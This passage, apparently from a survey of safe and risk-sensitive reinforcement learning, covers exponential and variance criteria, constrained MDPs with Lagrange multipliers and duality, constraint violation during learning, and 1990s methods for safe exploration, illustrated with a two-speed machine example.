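Discounting complicates the exponential criterion. Write the return as $r_0 + \gamma G$, where $G$ is now the discounted return from the next step on. Then

$$e^{\beta(r_0+\gamma G)} = e^{\beta r_0}\, e^{(\beta\gamma) G}.$$

The future therefore enters with the coefficient $\beta\gamma$ instead of $\beta$, and the Bellman equation links two different degrees of risk aversion:

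$$V(s,\beta) = \max_a\Big(R(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,e^{\beta\gamma V(s',\,\beta\gamma)}\Big).$$

After $t$ steps the coefficient is $\beta\gamma^t$, so the policy gradually becomes risk-neutral. Suppose the choice between the sure 5 and the gamble recurs at every step, with $\beta = -0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The optimal plan takes the sure 5 for the first twelve steps and gambles at every step after that, because discounting shrinks the stakes and the exponential criterion is closer to risk-neutral when stakes are smaller.

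Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, credit Jaquette with first noticing that the best policy may have to change with time. Chung and Sobel set out the theory in 1987, with optimality equations for discounted problems. One objection is that the plan depends on when planning starts. Someone who planned again after the twelfth choice, still with $\beta = -0.2$, would switch back to the sure 5. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) describes such reversals, caused only by the passage of time, as incompatible with rational decision-making.

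Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, prove that for every $\beta$ and every discount factor, some optimal policy uses the same rule at every step after a finite time. Earlier work had stated this result, but they found parts of its proof difficult to verify. They also show that a single stationary policy is optimal for $\beta = 0$ and for all negative $\beta$ close enough to zero.

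At $\gamma = 0.9$, the only optimal risk-neutral policy for the two-speed machine is to run it fast all the time. Since $\beta\gamma^t$ shrinks towards zero, the optimal risk-averse policy must eventually do the same, however negative $\beta$ is. With $\beta = -0.2$ and a cool start, the best plan runs the machine slow the first four times it is hot and fast from then on, which only delays the breakdown.

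Coraluppi and Marcus (1998), in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, describe two alternatives, due to Porteus and Eagle, that keep the risk aversion constant. In Porteus's version, the discount factor multiplies the certain equivalent of the future:

$$V(s) = \max_a\Big(R(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\log\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,e^{\beta V(s')}\Big).$$

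The best policy is then stationary, and for the machine at $\beta = -0.2$ it is always the careful policy. But a policy chosen this way does not generally maximise the expected value of any utility function of the total return, so the designer must choose between a stationary policy and an objective defined on the total return.

Computing a nearly optimal policy for the original criterion is fairly easy. Coraluppi and Marcus solve the problem for a finite number of steps and then follow any fixed policy, because discounting limits how much the later steps can contribute. For the machine, 51 steps bring the policy within 0.1 of the optimum. Zhang and colleagues adapt value iteration, linear programming and policy iteration to the discounted problem. They give explicit stopping rules, which they believe are the first for approximate methods of this kind, although Coraluppi and Marcus had already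 stated the error for their finite horizon. In Zhang and colleagues' value iteration, the number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

### The variance of the return

A more direct approach is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected return. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to compute the variance for a given stationary policy. Let $v(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ under a deterministic policy $\pi$. When the reward depends only on the state and action, the variance satisfies

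$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \gamma^2\Big[\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s,s')\,v(s')^2 - \Big(\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s,s')\,v(s')\Big)^2\Big] + \gamma^2\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s,s')\,\mathrm{Var}(s').$$

The bracket measures the uncertainty about which state comes next, and the last term measures the uncertainty that remains after that. Once the expected returns are known, the formula gives one linear equation per state. For a hot machine that always runs fast, the equation is $\mathrm{Var}(\text{hot}) = 4.56 + 0.794\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{hot})$, so the variance is about 22.1. From a cool start, the variance is 17.9, a standard deviation of about 4.2. The careful policy has no variance, and it scores higher than always running fast once the penalty exceeds about 0.11 per unit of variance.

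Sobel's example compares a sure income of 1.5 per step with waiting for a better one. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the sure income has an expected return of 3 and no variance. Waiting pays nothing at first, but at each step there is a one in five chance of moving to a state that pays 10 per step forever. Waiting has a slightly higher expected return, 10/3, but a variance of 13.89.

*An inequality for variances of the discounted rewards* (2009) proves that treating $\gamma$ as a survival probability instead of a weight on later rewards leaves the expected return unchanged but increases the variance. A machine that always runs slow and never breaks has a discounted return of exactly 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. If each step instead has a one in ten chance of being the last, the total still averages 10, but its variance is 90.

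### Why dynamic programming fails for variance

Although the variance of one policy is easy to evaluate, finding the best policy is hard because variance lacks a property that ordinary dynamic programming relies on. If one plan has a higher expected return than another from every state, it still does when the same first step precedes both. Sobel showed with a counterexample that variance doesn't behave this way. One plan gives a certain return of 1 from state 1, the other gives a certain return of 0, and both give a certain return of 2 from state 2, so neither has any variance. Now let both begin with a step that leads to state 2 with probability $a$ and otherwise to state 1. At $\gamma = 0.5$, their variances become $a(1-a)/4$ and $a(1-a)$. The plans no longer tie because the overall variance also depends on the gap between each plan's expected returns from the two states.

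The best action may also depend on past rewards. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives an example in which the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller then chooses 0 or 1 as the second reward. To eliminate the variance of the total reward, it must choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so it gives up a reward whenever the first was 1. A policy that depends only on the present state cannot do this.

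Penalising variance can lead to choosing a worse option even in a single decision. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 per unit of variance and the offer is an even chance of 1 or 12. The mean is 6.5 and the variance 30.25, so the offer scores about −2.6 and ranks below receiving nothing, although it always pays at least 1. Exponential utility never ranks a payoff below one that is certain to be smaller. In *Algorithmic aspects of mean–variance optimization in Markov decision processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2013) regard the difficulty of the variance problem as some support for using exponential utility instead.

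Filar, Kallenberg and Lee (1989), in *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, penalised a different quantity, the variability of the stream of rewards. For long-run averages, the unknowns are again the shares of time $x(s,a)$, and the average reward is $\rho = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,x(s,a)$. The objective is

$$\rho - \lambda\sum_{s,a}\big(R(s,a)-\rho\big)^2x(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty. This contains the square of $\rho$, so the program is no longer linear. Gosavi (2009) notes that a quadratic program solves this problem when the transition probabilities are known.

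The two kinds of variability can differ widely. The careful policy alternates between rewards of 2 and 1, so its stream has a variance of 0.25, but its return is the same in every run. With $\lambda$ above 2, running slow all the time scores higher on the objective than the careful policy does. That suits a factory that needs steady hourly output, but it makes less sense if the concern is an unlucky run.

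### Hardness and current methods

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved in 2011 that it is NP-hard to decide whether an MDP has a policy whose total reward has a mean above one given level and a variance below another, even over a finite number of steps. Their proof builds an MDP from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Half the runs end at once with a total reward of 0. The others pass through one state for each number, where the policy either adds the number to the total or subtracts it. The variance can be zero only if these runs also end with a total of 0, which requires an equal split.

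The result does not rule out methods that work well when the rewards are small whole numbers. Mannor and Tsitsiklis add the reward earned so far to the state. For the machine over 50 steps, there are at most 101 possible totals for each of its three conditions. The mean and the expected square of the total are then both linear in the occupation measure, so a linear program can find the exact minimum variance for a fixed mean. They repeat the calculation over a grid of means to approximate the whole trade-off. The running time is polynomial in the size of the rewards and in the accuracy required, but rewards with many digits can make it very long.

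Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, avoid the grid by guessing the mean. For a fixed guess $m$, the expected value of $(R-m)^2$ is an ordinary expected cost once the state includes past rewards, so dynamic programming can find the best policy. The algorithm then replaces $m$ with that policy's true mean and repeats. It reaches a local optimum after finitely many rounds, and Xia and Yu give a condition, which their portfolio problem meets, under which this is also the global optimum. In their experiments the algorithm also found the global optimum for queueing control, but only local optima for inventory management.

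### No state is forbidden

With a correct model, the exponential criterion guarantees the best trade-off between high returns and risk for the chosen $\beta$. The variance criterion offers the same in principle, but usually only approximate or local solutions are practical. Neither criterion rules out any state. A breakdown matters only through its effect on the return, and a large enough reward can always compensate for it. García and Fernández point out that a policy with a small variance can still carry a large risk. In the extreme case, a policy that is certain to wreck the machine at the tenth step has no variance.

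## 1985 to 2000: Lagrange multipliers, hard cases and unknown dynamics in constrained problems

Unlike a risk-averse objective, a constraint sets a limit on cost that no amount of reward can offset. Much of the theory of constrained MDPs in the 1980s and 1990s came from research on communication networks, where such limits were part of the service requirements. In *An Optimal Scheme for Two Competing Queues with Constraints*, Shwartz and Makowski (1985) modelled two kinds of traffic, such as voice and data, sharing one noisy channel as two queues competing for a single server. The controller minimises a long-run average cost subject to a constraint.

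Altman, in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, describes the service guarantees available on later networks. On an Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM) network, a user who kept to an agreed average and maximum sending rate could get a contract that bounded the probability of losing data, the delay, the variation in delay and the throughput for a whole session. Because voice, video and data needed different bounds, deciding which new calls to admit was harder than in telephony. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, also mention limits on how often a system crashes. They prefer long-run averages to discounting because a network handles a huge number of messages in a short time. Limiting the average is sensible for packet loss, since a phone call can tolerate losing a few packets in every thousand.

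### A price on the cost

Beutler and Ross studied how to maximize long-run average reward while keeping long-run average cost within a limit $d$, and solved this problem through a series of unconstrained MDPs. They assumed finitely many states, including at least one that the system can reach from every other state under every deterministic policy. Their method subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward at every step, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and solves the resulting MDP by dynamic programming. If the optimal policy's average cost exceeds $d$, $\lambda$ is too low. Beutler and Ross proved that this cost never rises as $\lambda$ grows, so a simple search finds the critical value of $\lambda$.

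A short argument shows why this works. Suppose $\pi$ is optimal for the penalised reward and its cost is exactly $d$. Then for any other policy $u$,

$$R(\pi) - \lambda d \;\ge\; R(u) - \lambda K(u), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\pi) \ge R(u) + \lambda\,\big(d - K(u)\big).$$

If $u$ respects the limit, the last term is not negative, and $u$ cannot earn more than $\pi$.

For the one-state machine, whose average cost is limited to 0.25, the penalised rewards are $10-\lambda$ for running fast and 4 for running slow. The best policy always runs fast when $\lambda$ is below 6 and always runs slow when it is above 6. At $\lambda = 6$ every mixture of the two is optimal for the penalised reward, so, as with the two-speed machine, the penalty alone doesn't determine which mixture is best within the limit.

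The same thing happens when the computer searches for $\lambda$ automatically. After each solution, it replaces $\lambda$ by $\lambda + \eta\,(K - d)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and keeps $\lambda$ from falling below zero. $\lambda$ rises by $0.75\eta$ per round while the machine runs fast and falls by $0.25\eta$ per round while it runs slow. It ends up hovering around 6, with the machine running fast in one round out of four. Averaged over rounds, $K$ matches $d$, but each policy either breaks the limit or leaves part of the allowance unused.

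Beutler and Ross proved that an optimal policy can be built from at most two deterministic policies, both optimal at the critical multiplier, by choosing between them at every step with a fixed probability. Finding that probability takes another search because the cost of the mixture varies with it continuously but not linearly.

### Duality and room to spare

The multiplier also gives a bound on what any policy can achieve. Define

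$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi \Big[ R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(K(\pi) - d\big) \Big].$$

For every $\lambda \ge 0$, $g(\lambda)$ is at least the best reward within the limit, since the penalty term never lowers the value of a policy that stays within the limit. The duality result is that the minimum of $g$ equals the best constrained reward. For the one-state machine, $g$ falls as $10 - 0.75\lambda$ until $\lambda = 6$ and then rises as $4 + 0.25\lambda$. Its minimum is 5.5, which matches the linear program's optimum. The equality requires allowing randomized policies, because the best deterministic policy within the limit has a reward of only 4.

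Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved that, under appropriate conditions, there is no duality gap for total expected costs in problems with countably infinite states. Queueing problems need this extension because their models often set no maximum queue length. The linear program then has infinitely many unknowns, so a computer cannot be expected to solve it exactly in finitely many operations. *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) gives two finite approximations whose values and policies converge to those of the infinite problem. Sometimes the infinite problem is easier to solve, and its solution gives a nearly optimal way to assign priorities among several finite queues.

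Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) brought this theory together in one book. It starts from occupation measures, reduces the control problem to a linear program, and uses the Lagrangian to derive the dual program by dynamic programming. One chapter applies the theory to a single queue with controlled inflow and service.

For the main theorem, Beutler and Ross assume that at least one deterministic policy meets the limit "with something to spare". Optimisation theory calls this requirement Slater's condition. It keeps the multiplier finite. Suppose some policy $\hat\pi$ has a cost of $d - \delta$, with $\delta > 0$, and let $R^*$ be the best constrained reward. At the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, duality gives $R^* \ge R(\hat\pi) + \lambda^*\delta$, and therefore

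$$\lambda^* \le \frac{R^* - R(\hat\pi)}{\delta}.$$

For the one-state machine with slow running as $\hat\pi$, the bound is $(5.5-4)/0.25 = 6$, which is exact.

If no policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit, the search for a multiplier may never end. For example, suppose the two speeds are replaced by a dial $a$ between 0 and 1, with a reward of $a$, a cost of $a^2$ and a cost limit of zero. The only permitted setting is 0. But for any multiplier $\lambda$ above one half, the penalised reward $a - \lambda a^2$ is highest at $a = 1/(2\lambda)$, which is above zero, so every finite multiplier leaves some violation. Beutler and Ross noted that such cases exist but had no general way to find the best policy in them. The difficulty doesn't arise with finitely many actions, because the linear program then gives a finite multiplier whenever some policy meets the limit.

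### Where dynamic programming fails

Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle of optimality: the rest of an optimal policy is also optimal from whatever state a run has reached. Haviv (1996) objected in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that a limit on expected frequencies can make the only optimal policy violate this principle.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through Haviv's example. The expected long-run share of time in bad states may be at most 12.5 per cent. From the starting state, half the runs enter a region where they earn nothing and spend 20 per cent of their time in bad states. The other half reach a state $y$, the only place where the controller has a choice. Action $b$ earns \$20 per step and leads to 10 per cent of the time in bad states, while action $a$ earns \$10 per step and leads to little enough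 time in bad states to satisfy the limit. Choosing $b$ would bring the expected share to $0.5\,(20 + 10) = 15$ per cent, so the optimal policy chooses $a$. Yet a run that started at $y$ could choose $b$, because its expected share would be 10 per cent, which is within the limit.

Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal at $y$, but for a different limit. The runs that went elsewhere have used part of the allowance, so the share $f$ left at $y$ must satisfy $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5f \le 0.125$, or $f \le 0.05$. They prove that this correction works in general when a suitable multiplier exists. Bellman's equation for the penalised reward holds with the same multiplier in every state that the optimal policy can reach, so only the limit has to change.

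This rescues the mathematics, but I doubt it would satisfy a person at $y$.

The limit at $y$ depends on events in runs that can no longer happen, and it can be too loose or too strict. Suppose nine runs in ten go to a region with no bad states and one in ten reaches $y$. The leftover limit at $y$ is then $0.125/0.1 = 1.25$, which exceeds 1, so the controller may spend all its time in bad states there. Chong and colleagues acknowledge this concern and conclude that constraints should apply only to things the decision-maker controls.

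Haviv preferred limits that hold on each run, as Ross and Varadarajan had proposed in 1989, because they do not conflict with Bellman's principle. But in Haviv's example, no policy could meet such a limit from the starting state, since half the runs spend 20 per cent of their time in bad states whatever the controller does. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a problem with an almost-sure limit on a discounted loss can be converted to a standard MDP, which dynamic programming can solve. The natural way to do this is to add the remaining allowance to the state. After a step with loss $c$, an allowance of $d$ becomes $(d-c)/\gamma$.

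In discounted problems with a limit on an expected cost, the best policy also depends on the starting state. For the two-speed machine with a limit of 0.05 on the expected discounted breakdown cost, the best policy runs fast in 44 per cent of hot steps if the machine starts cool, but in only 40 per cent if it starts hot. An operator who solved the problem again after the first step, with the original limit, would therefore change the policy without having learned anything new.

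### Two discount factors

Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that when reward and cost share one discount factor, an optimal policy can use the same rule at every step, even with continuous ranges of actions. In *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards*, they allowed a different discount factor for each quantity, as in production problems with several time scales. Some optimal policy then settles on a fixed deterministic rule after a finite number of steps. Before that, it may change with time and randomise, but randomisation adds at most as many actions as there are constraints.

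The one-state machine shows how this happens. Suppose its reward is discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step and its cost by 0.99, and the total discounted cost can be at most 5. Early output then counts for much more than late output, while early and late costs count almost equally, so the best plan uses up the cost allowance as early as possible. It runs the machine fast for five steps, fast with probability 0.10 at the sixth, and slow from then on. If the two discount factors are swapped, cost is discounted more heavily than reward, so the best plan postpones the harm. It runs the machine slow for six steps, chooses randomly between slow and fast at the seventh, and runs it fast from then on.

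### The best policy without random choice

Computing the best policy is much harder when the policy cannot randomise. In *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000), Feinberg proved that finding the best deterministic policy under discounted constraints is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give a fast method for every problem in the class NP. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a tour of a map can visit every city exactly once and return to the start.

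Finding a full tour of $N$ cities can be written as a constrained MDP in which each city is a state and each road is an action. If a deterministic policy returns to the start every $k$ steps, the discounted number of visits to the start is $1/(1-\gamma^k)$, counting the first. The policy's loop cannot be longer than $N$, and a loop of length $N$ is a full tour. An upper and a lower limit together require the discounted number of visits to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. A deterministic policy meets both limits only if it follows a full tour.

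The test fails if the policy can choose at random. With four cities and $\gamma = 0.9$, a full tour gives 2.91 discounted visits to the starting city, a three-city loop gives 3.69, and a route that never returns gives 1. A policy that takes the three-city loop in 71 per cent of runs and the route without return in the rest also averages 2.91, but never makes a full tour. The conference version, *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes and Hamiltonian cycles* (1997), notes that a minor modification makes the deterministic problem solvable in polynomial time. Allowing random choice has this effect, since the linear program then applies.

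The question had been open for nearly 25 years when McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, found a fast approximation. The method reverses the problem by looking for the lowest-cost policy that earns at least a required amount, and it adds this requirement to the state. At each step the controller chooses an action and assigns a requirement to each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the expected future requirement is at least the current one. For instance, if the one-state machine must earn 22 in four steps, it can run fast now and pass on a requirement of 12, which three slow steps will meet.

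The number of possible assignments grows exponentially with the number of next states, so McMahan considers the next states one at a time and rounds the requirements to a grid. Rounding affects the reward but not compliance with the limit. In polynomial time, the method finds a compliant policy whose reward is as close to the best as the user asks. These policies make no random choices, but unlike Feinberg's deterministic policies, they may act differently on two visits to the same state.

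The method covers a single limit on the expected cost, on the cost of every run, or on the running total at every moment. It does not cover a limit on the probability of exceeding a budget, or several limits at once, and McMahan cites proofs that no efficient approximation exists for those cases in general. For running totals, *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had earlier used policies that earn the optimal reward but may exceed the budget by a small chosen amount.

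### Learning the transition probabilities

The linear program and the multiplier search both require the transition probabilities. Ma, Makowski and Shwartz (1986), in *Estimation and Optimal Control for Constrained Markov Chains*, observed that implementing an optimal constrained policy raises several estimation problems. The random mixture is sensitive to errors in these probabilities. If a fast step breaks a hot machine with probability 0.03 but the operator believes the probability is 0.02, running fast in 44 per cent of hot steps gives an expected discounted breakdown cost of 0.073, almost 50 per cent above the limit of 0.05. The correct share would be about 32 per cent.

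Shwartz and Makowski had already given a simple recursive algorithm for their two queues that needs no prior knowledge of the statistical parameters. In *Adaptive control of constrained Markov chains* (1991), Altman and Shwartz treated general finite systems. They constructed two explicit policies that estimate the unknown transition probabilities while controlling the system, and proved that the estimates converge to the true probabilities and that both policies are optimal under the constraints. They applied the approach to several queues competing for one server. A companion article, *Adaptive control of constrained Markov chains: Criteria and policies* (1991), shows that a controller that has to learn the probabilities can achieve the same optimal cost as one that knows them from the beginning.

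The long-run average criterion explains this. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, proved that, under certain stability conditions, long-run average costs depend only on the limiting frequency with which the controller uses each action in each state. Nothing that happens in the first million steps affects that frequency. A learner could test a doubtful action at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It would make 1,000 tests in the first million steps and infinitely many in total, enough for its estimates to converge, while the share of time spent on tests would shrink to zero. If every test is dangerous, the average cost still satisfies the constraint, but the number of dangerous steps grows without bound.

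The theory also assumes the system can recover. In Altman and Shwartz's model, the system must eventually settle into a single set of states under each stationary policy. A machine that nobody replaces after a breakdown violates this assumption, because the same careful policy can leave one machine running forever while another stays broken.

Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, brought the multiplier into reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic method, the critic estimates the value of the current policy and the actor uses those estimates to improve it. The constrained version also adjusts the multiplier. The critic updates fastest, the actor more slowly, and the multiplier slowest of all. The policy therefore stays almost fixed while the critic estimates its value, and the actor has almost finished optimising before the multiplier changes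 much.

Borkar's analysis uses the envelope theorem from mathematical economics. When $\lambda$ changes slightly, the best penalised reward changes as if the policy had stayed the same, so wherever $g$ has a slope,

$$g'(\lambda) = d - K(\pi_\lambda),$$

where $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy at $\lambda$. To move $\lambda$ towards the minimum of $g$, the learner needs only the difference between the observed cost and the limit, and no transition probabilities. As with Altman and Shwartz's policies, the guarantee concerns the long run. A learner that starts with $\lambda = 0$ ignores the cost completely at first, and discovers the right price by exceeding the limit.

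### Counting violations during learning

Recent work measures constraint violation during learning. The learner faces $T$ episodes of fixed length, and $K_t$ is the expected cost of the policy it uses in episode $t$. Weak violation is the sum of $K_t - d$, so cautious episodes cancel out dangerous ones. Strong violation is the sum of $\max(0, K_t - d)$, which counts only the amounts above $d$. A learner that runs the one-state machine fast in every fourth episode and slow in the others has zero weak violation over each group of four, but its strong violation grows by 0.75 per group.

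*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Efroni and colleagues with introducing the strong measure. Their 2020 work achieved strong violation and strong regret (the reward lost in episodes that fall short of the constrained optimum) of order $\sqrt{T}$. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) obtained the same rates with an efficient method that updates the policy and the multiplier together. The previous result of this type was of order $T^{0.93}$. Ignoring constants, the improvement reduces the total over a million episodes from about 380,000 to 1,000.

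The margin by which a policy can satisfy the limits also matters here, because a small margin allows a very large multiplier. An earlier bound contained the factor $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ measures this margin, with a weaker bound of order $T^{3/4}$ when $\rho$ is tiny. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) removed the dependence on $\rho$ for random costs and achieved order $\sqrt{T}$ for both regret and strong violation, even if no policy satisfies the limits with any margin.

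A learner can reduce violations further by aiming below the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses planning against a slightly looser limit when small violations are acceptable and a slightly stricter one when they are not. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), the safety margin shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/6}$. With high probability and for large enough $T$, the total strong violation then grows no faster than a power of $\log T$, but the margins add up to a strong regret of order $T^{5/6}$, or about 100,000 over a million episodes, ignoring constants.

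Zero strong violation is also possible, and *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* dates the first such result with sublinear regret to 2021. OptPess-LP, an algorithm from that year, uses optimistic estimates of unknown rewards and pessimistic estimates of unknown costs. Pessimism alone cannot guarantee safety in the first episode, because the learner has no data and any untried policy might exceed the limit. That guarantee requires a policy already known to be safe.

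## 1992 to 2000: keeping a learner safe while it explores

A designer can give a learner a safe starting policy before its first step. During the 1990s, researchers in robotics and machine learning also tried giving learners controllers that were already safe, a teacher, a model that estimates its own error, or a program that checks every change to a plan. They proved less than the theorists of constrained MDPs did, but they were trying to prevent harm during learning, which results about long-run averages do not cover.

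### Building policies from safe parts

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, Singh, Barto and colleagues (1994) used whole controllers as the learner's actions, instead of elementary commands such as "accelerate left". Their simulated robot had to reach a goal as fast as possible without touching the walls. Given a map, a computer can assign each position a potential $\phi$, high near obstacles and low at the goal, by solving Laplace's equation, $\nabla^2\phi = 0$. In a solution, the potential at each point equals the average of the values around it. The open floor therefore has no local minimum where a robot that always moves toward lower potential could get stuck before reaching the goal.

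The solution depends on how the designer treats the walls. Holding the potential at a fixed high value along them (a Dirichlet condition) gives a controller $\pi_D$ that steers straight away from a nearby wall. Requiring the potential to stay level in the direction perpendicular to the wall (a Neumann condition) gives a controller $\pi_N$ that runs alongside it. In each state $s$, the learner chooses only a number $k(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the robot follows the blend

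$$\big(1-k(s)\big)\,\pi_D(s) + k(s)\,\pi_N(s).$$

At a wall, one direction points away from it and the other runs parallel to it, so no blend of the two points into the wall. On the open floor, the robot can stall only where the two directions are exactly opposite and $k$ makes them cancel, and the program can check for that. Singh and colleagues conclude that every choice of $k$ brings the robot to the goal without a collision, so the learner can experiment freely. Their proof has a small gap because it treats the blended directions as the slope of a single surface, which they may not be when $k$ varies from place to place. The proof therefore rules out stalling but does not strictly rule out circling an obstacle forever.

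The guarantee also holds only for a robot that can change direction instantly. The simulated robot's acceleration was limited, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to the experiments, and Singh and colleagues claim only a lower risk for such robots. In a world of two rooms joined by a corridor, Q-learning with the blended controllers performed as well after 100 trials as Q-learning with raw accelerations did after more than 20,000. The robot using raw accelerations hit the walls more than 200 times. Singh and colleagues give no crash count for the blended version. The raw version eventually found a solution 6 per cent better, because the fastest route was not a blend of the two controllers.

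In 1997, Manfred Huber and Roderic Grupen used an abstract model of what each of a four-legged robot's controllers could do to rule out unsafe choices before learning began. The robot then learned a turning gait in a single trial, without a teacher. This method protects the robot only if the model is right. Perkins and Barto later used Lyapunov functions to design the controllers that a learner could choose from.

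### Advice from a teacher

A person may recognise an unsafe choice when it comes up, even if nobody can list the unsafe choices in advance. Clouse and Utgoff (1992), in *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, added an interface that let a human teacher watch the learner and supply an action at any time. The learner treated that action as the correct one for the state, and otherwise followed its own policy. García and Fernández object that methods of this kind have no rule for when the teacher should step in, and that constant supervision may be too burdensome.

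Alternatively, the learner can ask for help. Clouse (1996) studied this approach in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, and García and Fernández describe two strategies from that work. In the first, the learner asks in a fixed percentage of steps, spaced evenly. In the second, it asks when the highest and lowest $Q$-values in a state are close together, on the assumption that it is then unsure what to do. But close values may also mean that the choice hardly matters. In a maze, a wrong turn usually adds only a few steps, so the true values are similar in almost every state and the learner never stops asking.

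The gap between action values is also a poor sign of danger. For a hot machine at $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of running fast and running slow differ by only 0.42, so a learner that asks whenever the gap is below 0.5 would ask at every hot step. One breakdown widens the gap to about 1, and the learner stops asking. That happens to be safe here, but after a lucky run the gap can also be large in favour of the dangerous action, and the learner won't ask then either.

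Other designs call on a teacher when the learner meets an unfamiliar state. In Hailu and Sommer's 1998 method, the learner starts with no stored experience. When it meets a state too far from everything in its memory, it calls the teacher, carries out the recommended action and stores the new case. García and Fernández later used a similar distance threshold, but they concede that waiting until the learner has crossed it may be too late. Their revised version makes the teacher's advice more likely as the distance grows.

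Rosenstein and Barto (2002, 2004) averaged the teacher's and learner's commands, with a weight that gradually shifts control to the learner. The formula resembles Singh and colleagues' blend but lacks the geometric argument. If the teacher would steer left around a tree and the learner right, the average goes into the tree. Even without averaging, the learner's safety depends on the teacher's judgement and the learner's ability to recognise when it needs help.

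### Caution where the model is uncertain

A learned model can provide a measure of unfamiliarity that depends on each action's consequences. Schneider (1997), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, had in mind a production line that runs conservatively. Its managers want faster responses but cannot risk losing much production, and the data cover only a small range of conditions. Control engineers had already studied such problems as dual control, which separates caution (allowing for errors in the model) from probing (taking risks to improve it), and Schneider used only the caution.

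The algorithm starts with data from an existing controller and fits a model that gives more weight to nearby data points. For each state $x$ and control $u$, the model predicts a probability distribution for the next state $x'$, which is narrow where there are plenty of data and wide where there are few. Dynamic programming then finds the lowest expected cost from each state,

$$V(x) = \min_u \Big( L(x,u) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\big] \Big),$$

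where $L$ is the cost of the current step. The program counts any state outside a fixed range as a failure, with a penalty of one million. An unfamiliar action has a wide distribution, part of which falls in the failure region, so it looks expensive even if the model's best guess is harmless. The controller runs the resulting policy, adds the new data to the model and repeats.

Schneider tested this on a simulated cart that must carry an upright pole to a target quickly without dropping it. A simple linear controller, built from 20 data points, balanced the pole and brought the cart to the target from a distance of 10, but crashed from farther away. Dynamic programming that treated the learned model as exact succeeded from a distance of 12 but failed beyond that, because the path it computed as best went far outside the data. The cautious version succeeded from a distance of 17.

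| Controller | Data points | Cost from a distance of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | Failure |
| Model taken as exact | 50 | Failure |
| Cautious, trial 1 | 50 | 12,393 |
| Cautious, trial 2 | 221 | 7,114 |
| Cautious, trial 3 | 272 | 6,270 |

In the first trial, the controller kept the pole within 0.13 radians (about 7 degrees) of upright and let the cart overshoot the target instead of braking hard. It moved the cart more aggressively as it gathered data, and never dropped the pole.

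Three successful trials on one simulated task are encouraging, but Schneider proves no safety guarantee. Because the penalty for failure is finite, saving 844 units of cost, the improvement between the last two trials, would justify accepting a predicted chance of failure of about 0.08 per cent. That prediction may be too low, because the calculation treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent, although Schneider acknowledges that they are highly correlated. If errors simply add up, their combined spread after 16 steps is four times that of a single step when they are independent, but 16 times when the model makes the same error every time.

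### Checking each change to a plan

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) wanted certainty about safety instead of a low estimated risk. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. Gordon considered the law too general to implement directly and replaced it with specific properties that a program can test, such as "Never delete a user's file."

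Each agent's plan is a finite-state automaton, a set of states with rules for which actions are possible in each state and where they lead. An evolutionary algorithm can produce the first plan in simulation. Before the agents go into service, a model checker searches everything the plan could do and either confirms a property or returns a counterexample. In service, the agent makes one small change to its plan at a time, and the checker examines the plan again after each one. If the new plan fails, the counterexample guides a repair or a different change.

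Gordon's running example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover collects samples, the other carries them to the lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. One property, an invariance, forbids the second rover to deliver while the lander is transmitting:

$$\Box\,\neg(\text{I-deliver} \wedge \text{L-transmit}),$$

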